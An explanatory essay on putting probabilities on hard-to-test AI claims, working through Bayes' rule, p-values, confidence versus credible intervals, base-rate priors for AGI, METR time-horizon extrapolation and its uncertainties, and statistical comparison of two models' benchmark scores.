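# Putting Probabilities on AI Claims That Are Hard to Test: Significance Tests, Bayesian Updating and the Quality of Evidence

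## What makes an AI claim hard to test, and the terms used to judge it

Few claims about artificial intelligence (AI) can be tested with a clean, repeated experiment. Someone who has to act on such a claim can still give it a probability and revise that probability as evidence comes in. The tools come from statistics, whose two main traditions are significance testing and Bayesian updating, and from forecasting research, which compares stated probabilities with what later happened. People apply them to claims that a model has or lacks some ability, that progress has sped up, or that a milestone will be reached by a certain date.

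One hard-to-test claim, from November 2026, is that AI is speeding up the development of AI at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The main figure, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a scale that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

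The 80% is an estimated share of the speedup. It doesn't measure how likely that estimate is to be right, so it gives no reason to assign the claim a probability of 80%. METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Changes in method moved the 1.9 figure to between 1.1 and 2.9, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Readers reacted very differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates because he already believed most of it, whereas by his account the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

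METR is one of five bodies that turn up again and again in disputes of this sort. The others are:

- Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the merged scale that Anthropic adapted for its own use.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks.
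- The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast well and collects probabilities from experts and from superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.
- Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities on dated questions and which combines them into a community forecast.

### Seven kinds of claim

The Anthropic claim combines two claims, one about a trend (progress sped up) and one about its cause (AI sped it up). Even perfect evidence of the trend would not show whether AI was the cause. Sorting a claim by kind before looking for evidence is useful because a result that settles one kind can be nearly useless for another.

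| Kind | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can break into a hardened network at least once | One genuine success, with a record of any help it had |
| Rate | It succeeds in at least 80% of runs | Many runs under fixed conditions, failures included |
| Absence | It cannot do this at a rate that matters | Many failures despite a serious effort to get a success |
| Comparison | It succeeds more often than an older model | Both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget |
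| Trend | The length of task that models can finish doubles every four months | Repeated measurement on a stable scale |
| Causal effect | Programmers work faster with AI than without it | Random assignment of people or tasks to AI or no AI |
| Long-run outcome | Machines will have taken over all human work by 2116 | Waiting, with only indirect signs until then |

One test can bear on several of these kinds of claim. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated network, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. One of those successes is enough to establish the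 existence claim. All 12 together are evidence about the rate, and the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol supports a comparison. The older model's failures are much weaker support for an absence claim, since more attempts or better tools might have produced a success. AISI also had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so these results don't give the rate for the versions that the public uses.

Claims that a model lacks an ability get harder to support as models improve. A test can put a ceiling on a model's ability only if the model fails a fair share of it, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even an enlarged suite of 228 tasks had relatively few that the newest models could not do. Adding harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two skilled people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours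 and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

Trend claims need a stable scale, and the best-known one is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's original data showed it doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, METR put the doubling time at 131 days on its enlarged suite, against 165 days on the old one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowance for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were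 less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The claim that horizons are doubling fast therefore deserves more confidence than the estimate of any particular model's horizon.

A measured acceleration in AI progress is still a claim about the tasks used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on three metrics, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have focused their training. A fourth metric had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), so there was little chance of detecting a change of pace even if there was one.

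Causal claims are the hardest to test, because nobody can build a second Anthropic whose staff work without AI. Asking the staff how much AI speeds them up is a poor substitute. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats this mismatch as a warning about subjective reports. The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to current ones, but the warning is still relevant. EconoTimes reports that some staff put the speedup as high as 12 times in informal polls at Anthropic, and METR gave those answers little weight.

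Random assignment does not ensure that a trial measures the right outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcome measures, such as speed, that AI can improve without changing the human skill in question. A trial that uses speed as its measure can give a valid estimate of AI's effect on speed without showing whether the skill improved.

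### Why the tests fall short

The most obvious problem is that studies often test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and compared the models in them with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the ECI, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers do not give a testing date, so many of the dates behind that figure are estimates. Among the 746 papers that do, the gap was 3.52 points. This is perhaps the safer number, though researchers who report dates may be more careful in other ways too. About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a claim such as "AI cannot diagnose this disease" is often based on a model that was already behind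 the best available when it was tested.

Retesting a model later is not always possible. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

Attempts are also few. METR's revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Sometimes attempts are also hidden. A company can run a demonstration fifty times and publish the one that worked, and an outsider who sees only the video can't tell that there were other attempts.

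A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort someone makes to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. METR ran five models on the same tasks under two sets of testing software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the older software, and o3's time horizon dropped from 94 minutes to 78 with the switch, although the model itself had not changed. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, conclude more generally that a benchmark score is an inference about ability, even though people present it as a direct measurement, and that this inference depends on assumptions about what being able to do the task means. Inferring from a score how a system will behave outside the test is harder still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on benchmarks does not reliably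 predict how a system behaves in actual use.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, would arrive only once and has not arrived yet, so nobody has a record of forecasting it correctly. Sarma and colleagues add that accuracy on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Small differences in wording can also greatly change the answers to long questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An experiment this year could shift opinion about either date, but it could not show which forecast was right.

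### Probability as degree of belief, and Bayes' rule

The claim that Anthropic's progress in October 2026 had roughly doubled in pace is either true or false, so giving it a probability of 40% makes sense only if probability measures someone's degree of belief, given their evidence. Someone who gives it 40% should be indifferent between a prize that depends on the claim being true and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with 40 red balls in 100.

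Degrees of belief can differ from person to person without being arbitrary, because we can check them against the outcomes of many predictions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the events given a 20% probability happen. Calibration is not enough, since someone can achieve it by giving every question the long-run average while knowing nothing about any particular case. Scoring rules also reward forecasters for distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones.

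Bayes' rule governs how a belief should change. The prior is the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Suppose a sceptic gave a 10% probability to the claim that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an investigation like METR's had a 60% chance of reporting such a doubling if it was real and a 10% chance if it was not. The Bayes factor is 60/10 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such claims, the 10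 true ones would produce 6 positive reports and the 90 false ones would produce 9, so 6 of the 15 positive reports would be correct.

Someone who started at 90% goes to 98% on the same evidence, a move of 8 points compared with the sceptic's 30. Reactions to METR's report roughly followed this pattern, which need not mean that either side misread the report.

They may also disagree about the Bayes factor. EconoTimes says METR's estimate could have risen without a real change of that size because models were fitted too closely to the benchmarks or because Anthropic grew comparatively slowly in the earlier period. A reader who takes these possibilities seriously might raise the chance of a false report from 10% to 30%. The factor then drops to 2, and the sceptic ends at 18% instead of 40%. Most of the useful argument about a claim like this one is over the Bayes factor.

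### p-values and two kinds of interval

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, usually "no difference". The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those seen if the null hypothesis were true. For example, if the null hypothesis is that GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy in half of its runs, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs is 0.5^12, or about 0.0002, so that result is strong evidence against a rate of one half.

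A p-value is a statement about data in relation to a hypothesis, not about the hypothesis itself, as Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) explain in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. People so often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true that the American Statistical Association issued a formal statement against the error. The two numbers can be very different. For example, a company might try 100 changes to a model, of which 10 really help. Its test detects a real improvement 80% of the time and, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, also flags 5% of the useless changes. The company should expect the test to flag 8 real improvements and 4.5 useless changes, so 36% of its "significant" improvements are useless. Bayes' rule gives the same result, with prior odds of 1 to 9 and a Bayes factor of 80/5 = 16.

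Intervals are easy to misread in the same way. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the data, which is what most people think a confidence interval does. For 12 successes in 12 runs, a standard one-sided confidence interval for the success rate goes from 78% to 100%. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives a credible interval from 79% to 100%. The two are close here, but someone who began with serious doubts about the model would get a lower credible interval from the same runs, while the confidence interval would not change.

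METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one method of analysis, and reasonable methods produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR separately judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, and said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Mowshowitz labels this last range "CI", which can mean either a confidence interval or a credible interval. Strictly, the range is neither, because METR did not give a probability for it. The confidence interval is too narrow to use alone when deciding what to believe about Anthropic, because it leaves out the uncertainty about method.

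## Writing the question and setting a starting probability

A forecast can be scored only if the people who disagree about it now will later agree on what happened. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has a date, unlike most such claims, but no agreed test of whether powerful AI has arrived. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, restates the prediction so that events could prove it false, and gives the restated version a probability of about 6%. That figure applies to the essay's definition, and a looser definition would deserve a higher probability on the same evidence.

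### From a vague claim to a question

Suppose two people bet on whether AI will soon be able to do a month of work on its own. They might never agree on who won. To make the question usable, the writer has to specify a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge, and decide how to handle awkward cases.

| Part | What the vague version leaves open | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Which AI, what work, how often it must succeed | The 50% time horizon of any AI model on METR's main suite of software tasks |
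| Threshold | Whether "a month" means computer time or human work | At least 167 hours of skilled-human time, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year |
| Date | When "soon" ends | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Who decides | The central estimate on METR's website on that day |
| Edge cases | Everything else | A new suite counts if METR makes it the main one. A lower bound counts only if it is 167 hours or more. Later corrections don't count. If METR can no longer measure horizons this long, the question lapses. |

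Most of the cases in the last row have already come up. METR changed its task suite in January 2026. In a March 2026 note, it described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A correction of that size would reduce a published horizon of 180 hours to 144, so the writer has to decide beforehand which figure counts. The lapse rule matters too, because no task in the suite at that time would have taken a person more than 30 hours.

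The judge needs access to the facts. A judge would be unable to resolve a question about how much AI speeds up work inside Anthropic, given how much of METR's evidence the company redacted. Even an exact definition can leave a judge with nothing to observe. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI timelines, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to guess what it would do.

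Making a question precise takes work, and the precise version can end up asking about something other than what was intended. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that a colleague knew of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI". Sempere's group even needed a rule for "leading lab", and counted any lab that, within the past two years, had done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. All such rules can miss what they were meant to capture, and so can the rewritten question above. It asks about a number on METR's website, and METR could publish 167 hours while AI still failed at most month-long jobs. Sempere's partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index, but this costs more and is tedious for the forecasters.

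A clear question can still be useless. Sempere's larger complaint was that most forecasting questions about AI had not been tied to decisions. The first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress were about the number of language-processing papers that would appear online by 2030, software's contribution to US GDP, and the graphics performance a dollar would buy. By contrast, someone thinking of starting a company can look up how often startups succeed and use the answer to decide.

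To see whether a question bears on a decision, it helps to find the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a software firm is considering a three-year contract with an outside programming team, and would refuse it if the chance that AI could do most of the work by 2028 were above 40%. A forecast that raised the firm's estimate from 30% to 50% would change its decision, but one that raised it from 10% to 25% would not. The firm would probably do best to test AI on its own code and have its own reviewers judge the results, with METR's horizon as one piece of evidence among others.

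The complaint has lost some force since 2023. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of time horizons helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. People do act on such numbers, but they still have to work out what a horizon in hours implies for the choice they face.

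### Starting from a record of failure

Some questions have no trend to extrapolate, only a run of years in which the event did not happen. AGI is the standard example. If research on it began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, there have been 70 years without a success. The observed frequency is 0 out of 70, but zero can't be the right probability for next year, because the same reasoning would have ruled out every invention before it was made.

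Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero. Let θ be the unknown chance of success in any one year, and treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)^n. Bayes' rule weights each value of θ by that probability, and the chance of success next year is the weighted average of θ. With both integrals running from 0 to 1:

P(next year) = ∫θ(1 − θ)^n dθ / ∫(1 − θ)^n dθ = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

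For n = 70 this is 1/72, or 1.4%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, describes two faults in the rule. People using it at Dartmouth would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years. The rule also depends on what counts as a trial. With one trial a day instead of one a year, the chance for the first year alone rises to 99.7%. After 70 years this second fault has nearly vanished, because the record now far outweighs the prior, and daily trials also give 1.4% for the coming year. The fault remains serious for questions with a short record, such as whether a model can do something that people have been trying for only a few months.

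Davidson's generalisation replaces the assumption that all values of θ are equally likely with a prior that has two settings. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance of success on the very first attempt. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to p: it is as if the forecaster had already seen v successes in v/p trials. Adding n real failures leaves v successes in v/p + n trials, so

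P(next trial) = v/(v/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case p = 1/2 and v = 1. If p is 1/100, then after 100 failures the probability falls to 1/200 with v = 1, but only to 1/110 with v = 10.

For AGI, p = 1/300, v = 1 and n = 70 give a probability of 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27%. Seventy years of failure have lowered the probability only slightly, from 0.33%, because a long run of failures is to be expected if the yearly chance is about 1 in 300. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(1/p + n + m − 1), which gives the last column below.

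| First-trial probability | Next year, after 70 failures | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The evidence is the same in every row. All the disagreement comes from p, and p comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Davidson looked at four:

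- ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build
- technologies under development in 2020 that might transform society
- past technologies that did transform work and society
- notable mathematical conjectures and how long they took to resolve

We can get p from such a list by counting the successes within some period and working backwards. If three out of ten projects succeeded within 50 years, the formula gives a p of about 1/118 and a 0.53% probability of AGI next year. If only one did, p is about 1/451 and next year's probability is 0.19%. The two extra successes almost triple next year's probability, and whether such projects belong on the list is subjective. For example, people can disagree about whether nuclear fusion is comparable to AGI and, if it is, whether to count it as a failure or as unfinished.

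Davidson also defined a trial in other ways, such as each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. If that computing power doubles in a year, the year counts as about 70 trials instead of one. With calendar years as trials, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%, the same figure that p = 1/300 gives. Using researchers' working years raised it to 8%, and using computing power raised it to 15%, with a range from 2% to 25%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%.

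Numbers like these leave out how close existing systems are to the goal. In 2021 Davidson saw this as a reason to think the near-term probabilities were too high, because AI at the time fell far short. By late 2026 models can finish some software tasks that take a person more than a day, so the same omission probably now makes the prior too low. The prior is still worth computing, if only because simple baselines sometimes beat forecasters. Sempere cautions that, whatever the prior, Bayesian updating works only if the true hypothesis is among those listed, and most observers had not listed the rise of language models. A forecaster can allow for this by reserving a few per cent for outcomes that none of the listed hypotheses describe.

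### From a trend to a date

When there is a trend, the base rate of failure matters much less. For the month-of-work question, the trend comes from METR, and its reliability depends on how METR produces each point on the chart.

METR first times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each model on each task, typically eight times, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

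P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are the two numbers METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. Because the same two numbers describe the whole curve, METR (2026) warns that the horizons at different success rates are not independent estimates. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

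The doubling time comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon plotted against release date. The estimate depends heavily on the start date. On its revised suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days with a line starting in 2023 and 89 days with one starting in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the faster pace as a tenfold rise each year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

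To turn this into a date, multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed:

months = doubling time × log2(target/current horizon)

Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log2(6.2), or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months and gives a date of early September 2027. At the old rate of seven months, it takes about 18 months and gives roughly June 2028, so the choice of doubling time moves the date by about 9 months. An error in the current horizon has a smaller effect at the faster rate. If 27 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the number of doublings changes by 1.2 and the date by about 4 months.

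A straight line may also be the wrong shape. For its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its metrics, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. A curve with more bends can always fit the past better, so Epoch tested each curve on data not used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early AI models, measured its errors on models from the next six months, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. On the three metrics that showed acceleration, including METR's horizon, a pair of straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

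The choice of curve hardly matters for a near date. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The 167-hour horizon then arrives after 8.7 months instead of 9.5. But ten doublings would take 23 months instead of 36, and after 36 months the curve would have passed through infinitely many doublings. Data that can't separate these curves can support a forecast for 2027 but provide very little evidence about 2030.

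### What the intervals leave out

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to measure how much the horizon varies. The intervals therefore reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty. This often amounts to a factor of two in each direction. The intervals don't include uncertainty about the human times or the shape of the curve.

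The human times are uncertain, especially for the longest tasks, few of which METR has timed people on. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the suite as relying on an expert's estimate. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise inflates the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest will include many whose length someone overestimated. METR tried to measure the effect by adding extra noise, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% was possible.

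ErnestScribbler found a bias in the opposite direction. METR's task lengths use only successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed looks easier than it was. Accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction and the earlier one are similar in size and opposite in sign, so together they are a reason to doubt the estimate more but little reason to change it. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by only 14%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because METR has not released the data needed. If it did, the doubling time itself could change.

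The choice of curve can also affect the horizon in odd ways. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The model's record was now strictly better, yet its horizon fell to 9 hours, because without those few silly mistakes the fitted curve dropped more steeply. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by as much as 100%. Leaving out public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks on which METR thinks the model's high scores were legitimate. Most of these variants stay inside the published intervals, but that is a weak check for Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

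The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so eight attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range. Their topics were public, so a company could train towards them, perhaps without meaning to. One reply was that six years of earlier data and similar results from other datasets also support the trend. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't make the estimate for any one model more reliable.

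Nguyen and Fithian mainly criticize the use of human time as the unit. They let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any steadily rising shape, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps on METR's chart. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into hours, the result, once rescaled, almost matched METR's chart. So the chart seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, but there is some doubt about the conversion into hours. The 167-hour question depends on that conversion, and the relation found on tasks of up to 30 hours may not hold for longer ones.

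### Whose tasks, and what standard

A time horizon depends on the kind of task as well as the model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put horizons at 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and competition mathematics, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons also depend on the standard of success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period.

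Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this point most forcefully, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the in-house horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

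Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is a horizon at 50% success. If the slope β were 0.6, the horizon at 80% success would be about 2.7 hours, or 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Much of the rest could come from impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection. Suppose that 15% of the jobs people give AI at work cannot be done as described. A model must then succeed at 94% of the possible jobs to succeed at 80% of all jobs, which makes the horizon ten times shorter with the same slope. These values are invented to show that an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to a few impossible tasks.

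A steady share of impossible tasks would not explain slow growth, though. The slow growth is the stronger part of Naam's case, even though it covers only four months at one company. Other evidence also suggests that test scores overstate the models' abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores.

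METR's trend can also be too low for some tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. A reasonable estimate for the best models of 2026 could therefore be anything from minutes to years, depending on the tasks and the standard of success. An estimate for messy office work should start well below METR's trend, and one for translating a large program into another language should start above it.

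### A forecast overtaken in weeks

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 5 March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

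In the January numbers, growth from 5 hours to 24 in a year requires doubling every 5.3 months, and reaching 40 requires doubling every four months. On METR's old suite, the pace since 2024 was a doubling every 109 days, which would have led to about 50 hours. Cotra's range therefore gave less than a 20% chance that the most recent pace would continue, which is a lot of confidence in a slowdown given how uncertain the trend was.

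Cotra declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally and based the revision on other evidence too. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. Even so, METR's figure in November was 27 hours, well inside the January range and far below 100. That figure came from new and harder tasks, so it does not show that either forecast was right. Changes in the tasks can move other people's forecasts too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters moved the median date for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The reasons included the switch to METR's new suite, as well as newly tested models and revised judgements.

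The deadline for the month-of-work question is 13.4 months after METR's November report. The calculation assumes that one standard deviation of error in the current horizon is a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they reach a month of work after 9.5 months, give or take 4.3, and the chance of making the deadline is 82%. If they double every seven months, they reach it after 18.4 months, give or take 8.4, and the chance is 27%. A forecaster who gives the faster trend 60% of the weight and the slower one 40% gets a starting probability of 60%.

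The 60% is the chance that a model reaches 167 hours, but METR must also be able to measure a horizon that long. Suppose there is a one-half chance that it can, whatever the models can do. Under the rule in the table, the question lapses if METR can't measure such horizons, so the forecast stays at 60%. If the writer had counted that outcome as a "no", the right forecast would be 30%. That 30-point difference is larger than the 22-point change from giving the faster trend all of the weight.

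## Comparing AI models: what a p-value says and what to report instead

Benchmark scores usually appear in comparisons. When a company reports that its new model answered more questions correctly than a competitor's, readers conclude that the new model is better. The gap is often so small that a different set of questions could have reversed it, but few people check. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

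Suppose a firm is choosing between two models and gives both the same 100 questions. The first gets 70 right and the second 62. Both are right on 56 questions and both are wrong on 24. The first model alone is right on 14, and the second alone on 6.

### Three answers from one set of results

The simplest test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. With an average score of 0.66, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.66 × 0.34/100), or 6.7 points. A gap of 8 points is 1.19 standard errors, so p is about 0.23.

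That test ignores that both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, which adds noise to each score but cancels out when the models are compared question by question. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the 20 questions on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 6, in either direction, would be about 0.115. That is half the p-value from the first test, using the same data.

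The third calculation is Bayesian. Let q be the chance that the first model is the right one when the two disagree, and assume that all values of q are equally likely at the start. After 14 wins and 6 losses, the posterior for q is proportional to q^14 × (1 − q)^6. The probability that the first model is better, meaning that q is above one half, is then about 0.96.

The p-value of 0.115 is the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the models are equal, while 0.96 is the probability that the first model is better, given the split and the prior. Subtracting the p-value from 1 gives 0.885, which is neither of these. With a flat prior, though, the p-value and the posterior probability are exactly linked. If we count only the splits that favour the first model at least this strongly, and give the observed 14-to-6 split half weight because it sits on the boundary,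 the p-value becomes 0.039, which is also the posterior probability that the second model is better. Doubling it gives the "mid-p" value of 0.078, used in the version of McNemar's test that Arawjo recommends for small samples. Much of the apparent conflict between 0.115 and 0.96 therefore comes from how the splits are counted.

If the two models cost the same, the firm should pick the first, even if the p-value is above 0.05. If switching is expensive, the firm needs to know how large the advantage is. Under the same flat prior, there is about a 73% chance that the first model is more than 5 points better, and about a 30% chance that it is more than 10 points better.

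The 0.96 depends on the prior, and a sceptic will get less from the same answers.

| Prior | Probability that the first model is better |
|---|---|
| All values of q equally likely | 0.96 |
| As if 18 earlier disagreements had split 9 to 9 | 0.90 |
| As if 98 earlier disagreements had split 49 to 49 | 0.77 |
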